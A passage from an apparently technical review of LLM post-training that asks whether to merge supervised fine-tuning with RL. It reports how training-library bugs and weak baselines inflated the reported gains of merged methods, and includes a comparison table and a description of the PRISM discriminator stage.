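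None of these recipes includes a reward fitted jointly to demonstrations and preferences, so capable models can be trained without one. But the recipes rarely include results for the alternatives, so we can't conclude that a joint reward would make the models worse. Teams have limited money and time, and separate stages make faults easier to trace and let teams train specialist models in parallel. These are good reasons to keep the stages separate even if a joint method would give slightly better answers.

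The recipes are also not independent evidence. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* states that its first two stages follow established recipes, and *K2-Horizon* generated much of its SFT data with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. A method that performed well in early projects can spread this way without anyone repeating the comparison that justified it.

### Merging SFT with RL on checkable answers

Much of the recent work on merging stages concerns problems with checkable answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer to a math problem and rewards the model based on whether it is correct. Developers usually train on worked solutions before using RL, so the question of whether to combine the two stages arises here too. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the hoped-for benefit of combining them as continuous support from demonstrations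 while the model learns from its own mistakes, and lists interference between the two gradients as the main danger.

Several papers reported that merged methods beat SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that faulty baselines explained much of the reported gain. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded most of the gradient when training split a batch into smaller pieces and kept the optimiser in CPU memory to save GPU memory. A second bug, in software built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss incorrectly. Together, the bugs lowered an SFT model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3. The merged methods ran on different software that did not have the first bug. Another paper had used a learning rate ten times lower for its SFT baseline, which lowered its score by a similar amount.

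Limozin and colleagues corrected the baseline and compared it with five merged methods. All used the same 46,000 training problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | How it combines SFT and RL | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Other subjects, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | In order | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
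| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | In order | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | Both losses in every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | SFT when every attempt at a problem fails, otherwise RL | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | The model continues from the start of an expert solution | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates between SFT and RL | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | Adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

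On mathematics, the ordinary pipeline beat every merged method on both models, and on Llama it scored twice as high as the best of them. Extra computation doesn't explain the result on Qwen. The version with 50 steps of RL still scored higher on mathematics, using about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations against 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. SRFT did better on the other subjects, science and general knowledge.

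The comparison has weak points. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers, which used a different prompt format for Llama. They also didn't test a merged stage that starts from a properly trained SFT model, though they acknowledge that this might improve on the ordinary pipeline.

The Llama results suggest that order matters because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Llama could solve few of the problems at first, so nearly all its attempts earned zero reward. After SFT, it already earned about 60% of the available reward at the first step of RL. A learned reward model gives different scores to two answers even when neither is good, so RLHF may have less need for a separate first stage, though AIHF's own language-model runs also began from SFT models.

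A checker also removes the problem that AIHF was mainly designed to solve. It applies the same test of correctness to every answer, however unusual, so the reward does not go out of date as the policy changes. Good results from staged RLVR are therefore weak evidence about a pipeline that freezes a reward model learned from preferences. The lesson about baselines does carry over. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained with DeepSpeed, and if they used the affected settings, the bug could have weakened both their merged and split runs.

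*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps SFT and RL as separate stages and adds a joint stage between them. Its method, PRISM, is for models that answer questions about images. After SFT, PRISM uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a discriminator to score demonstrations above the policy's current answers, and it trains the policy to raise the discriminator's score for those answers. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the policy's answers. Ordinary RLVR follows. The middle stage closely resembles the $\log\sigma$ version of AIHF's demonstration term, with no preference data or KL penalty.

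Compared with SFT followed directly by RL, PRISM raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points on an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures measure the effect of the whole added stage, including its extra policy training, so they don't isolate the benefit of updating the discriminator. They do show that a reward learned from demonstrations and updated on current outputs can be useful in a staged pipeline, and that a developer can add one between SFT and RL while keeping both.
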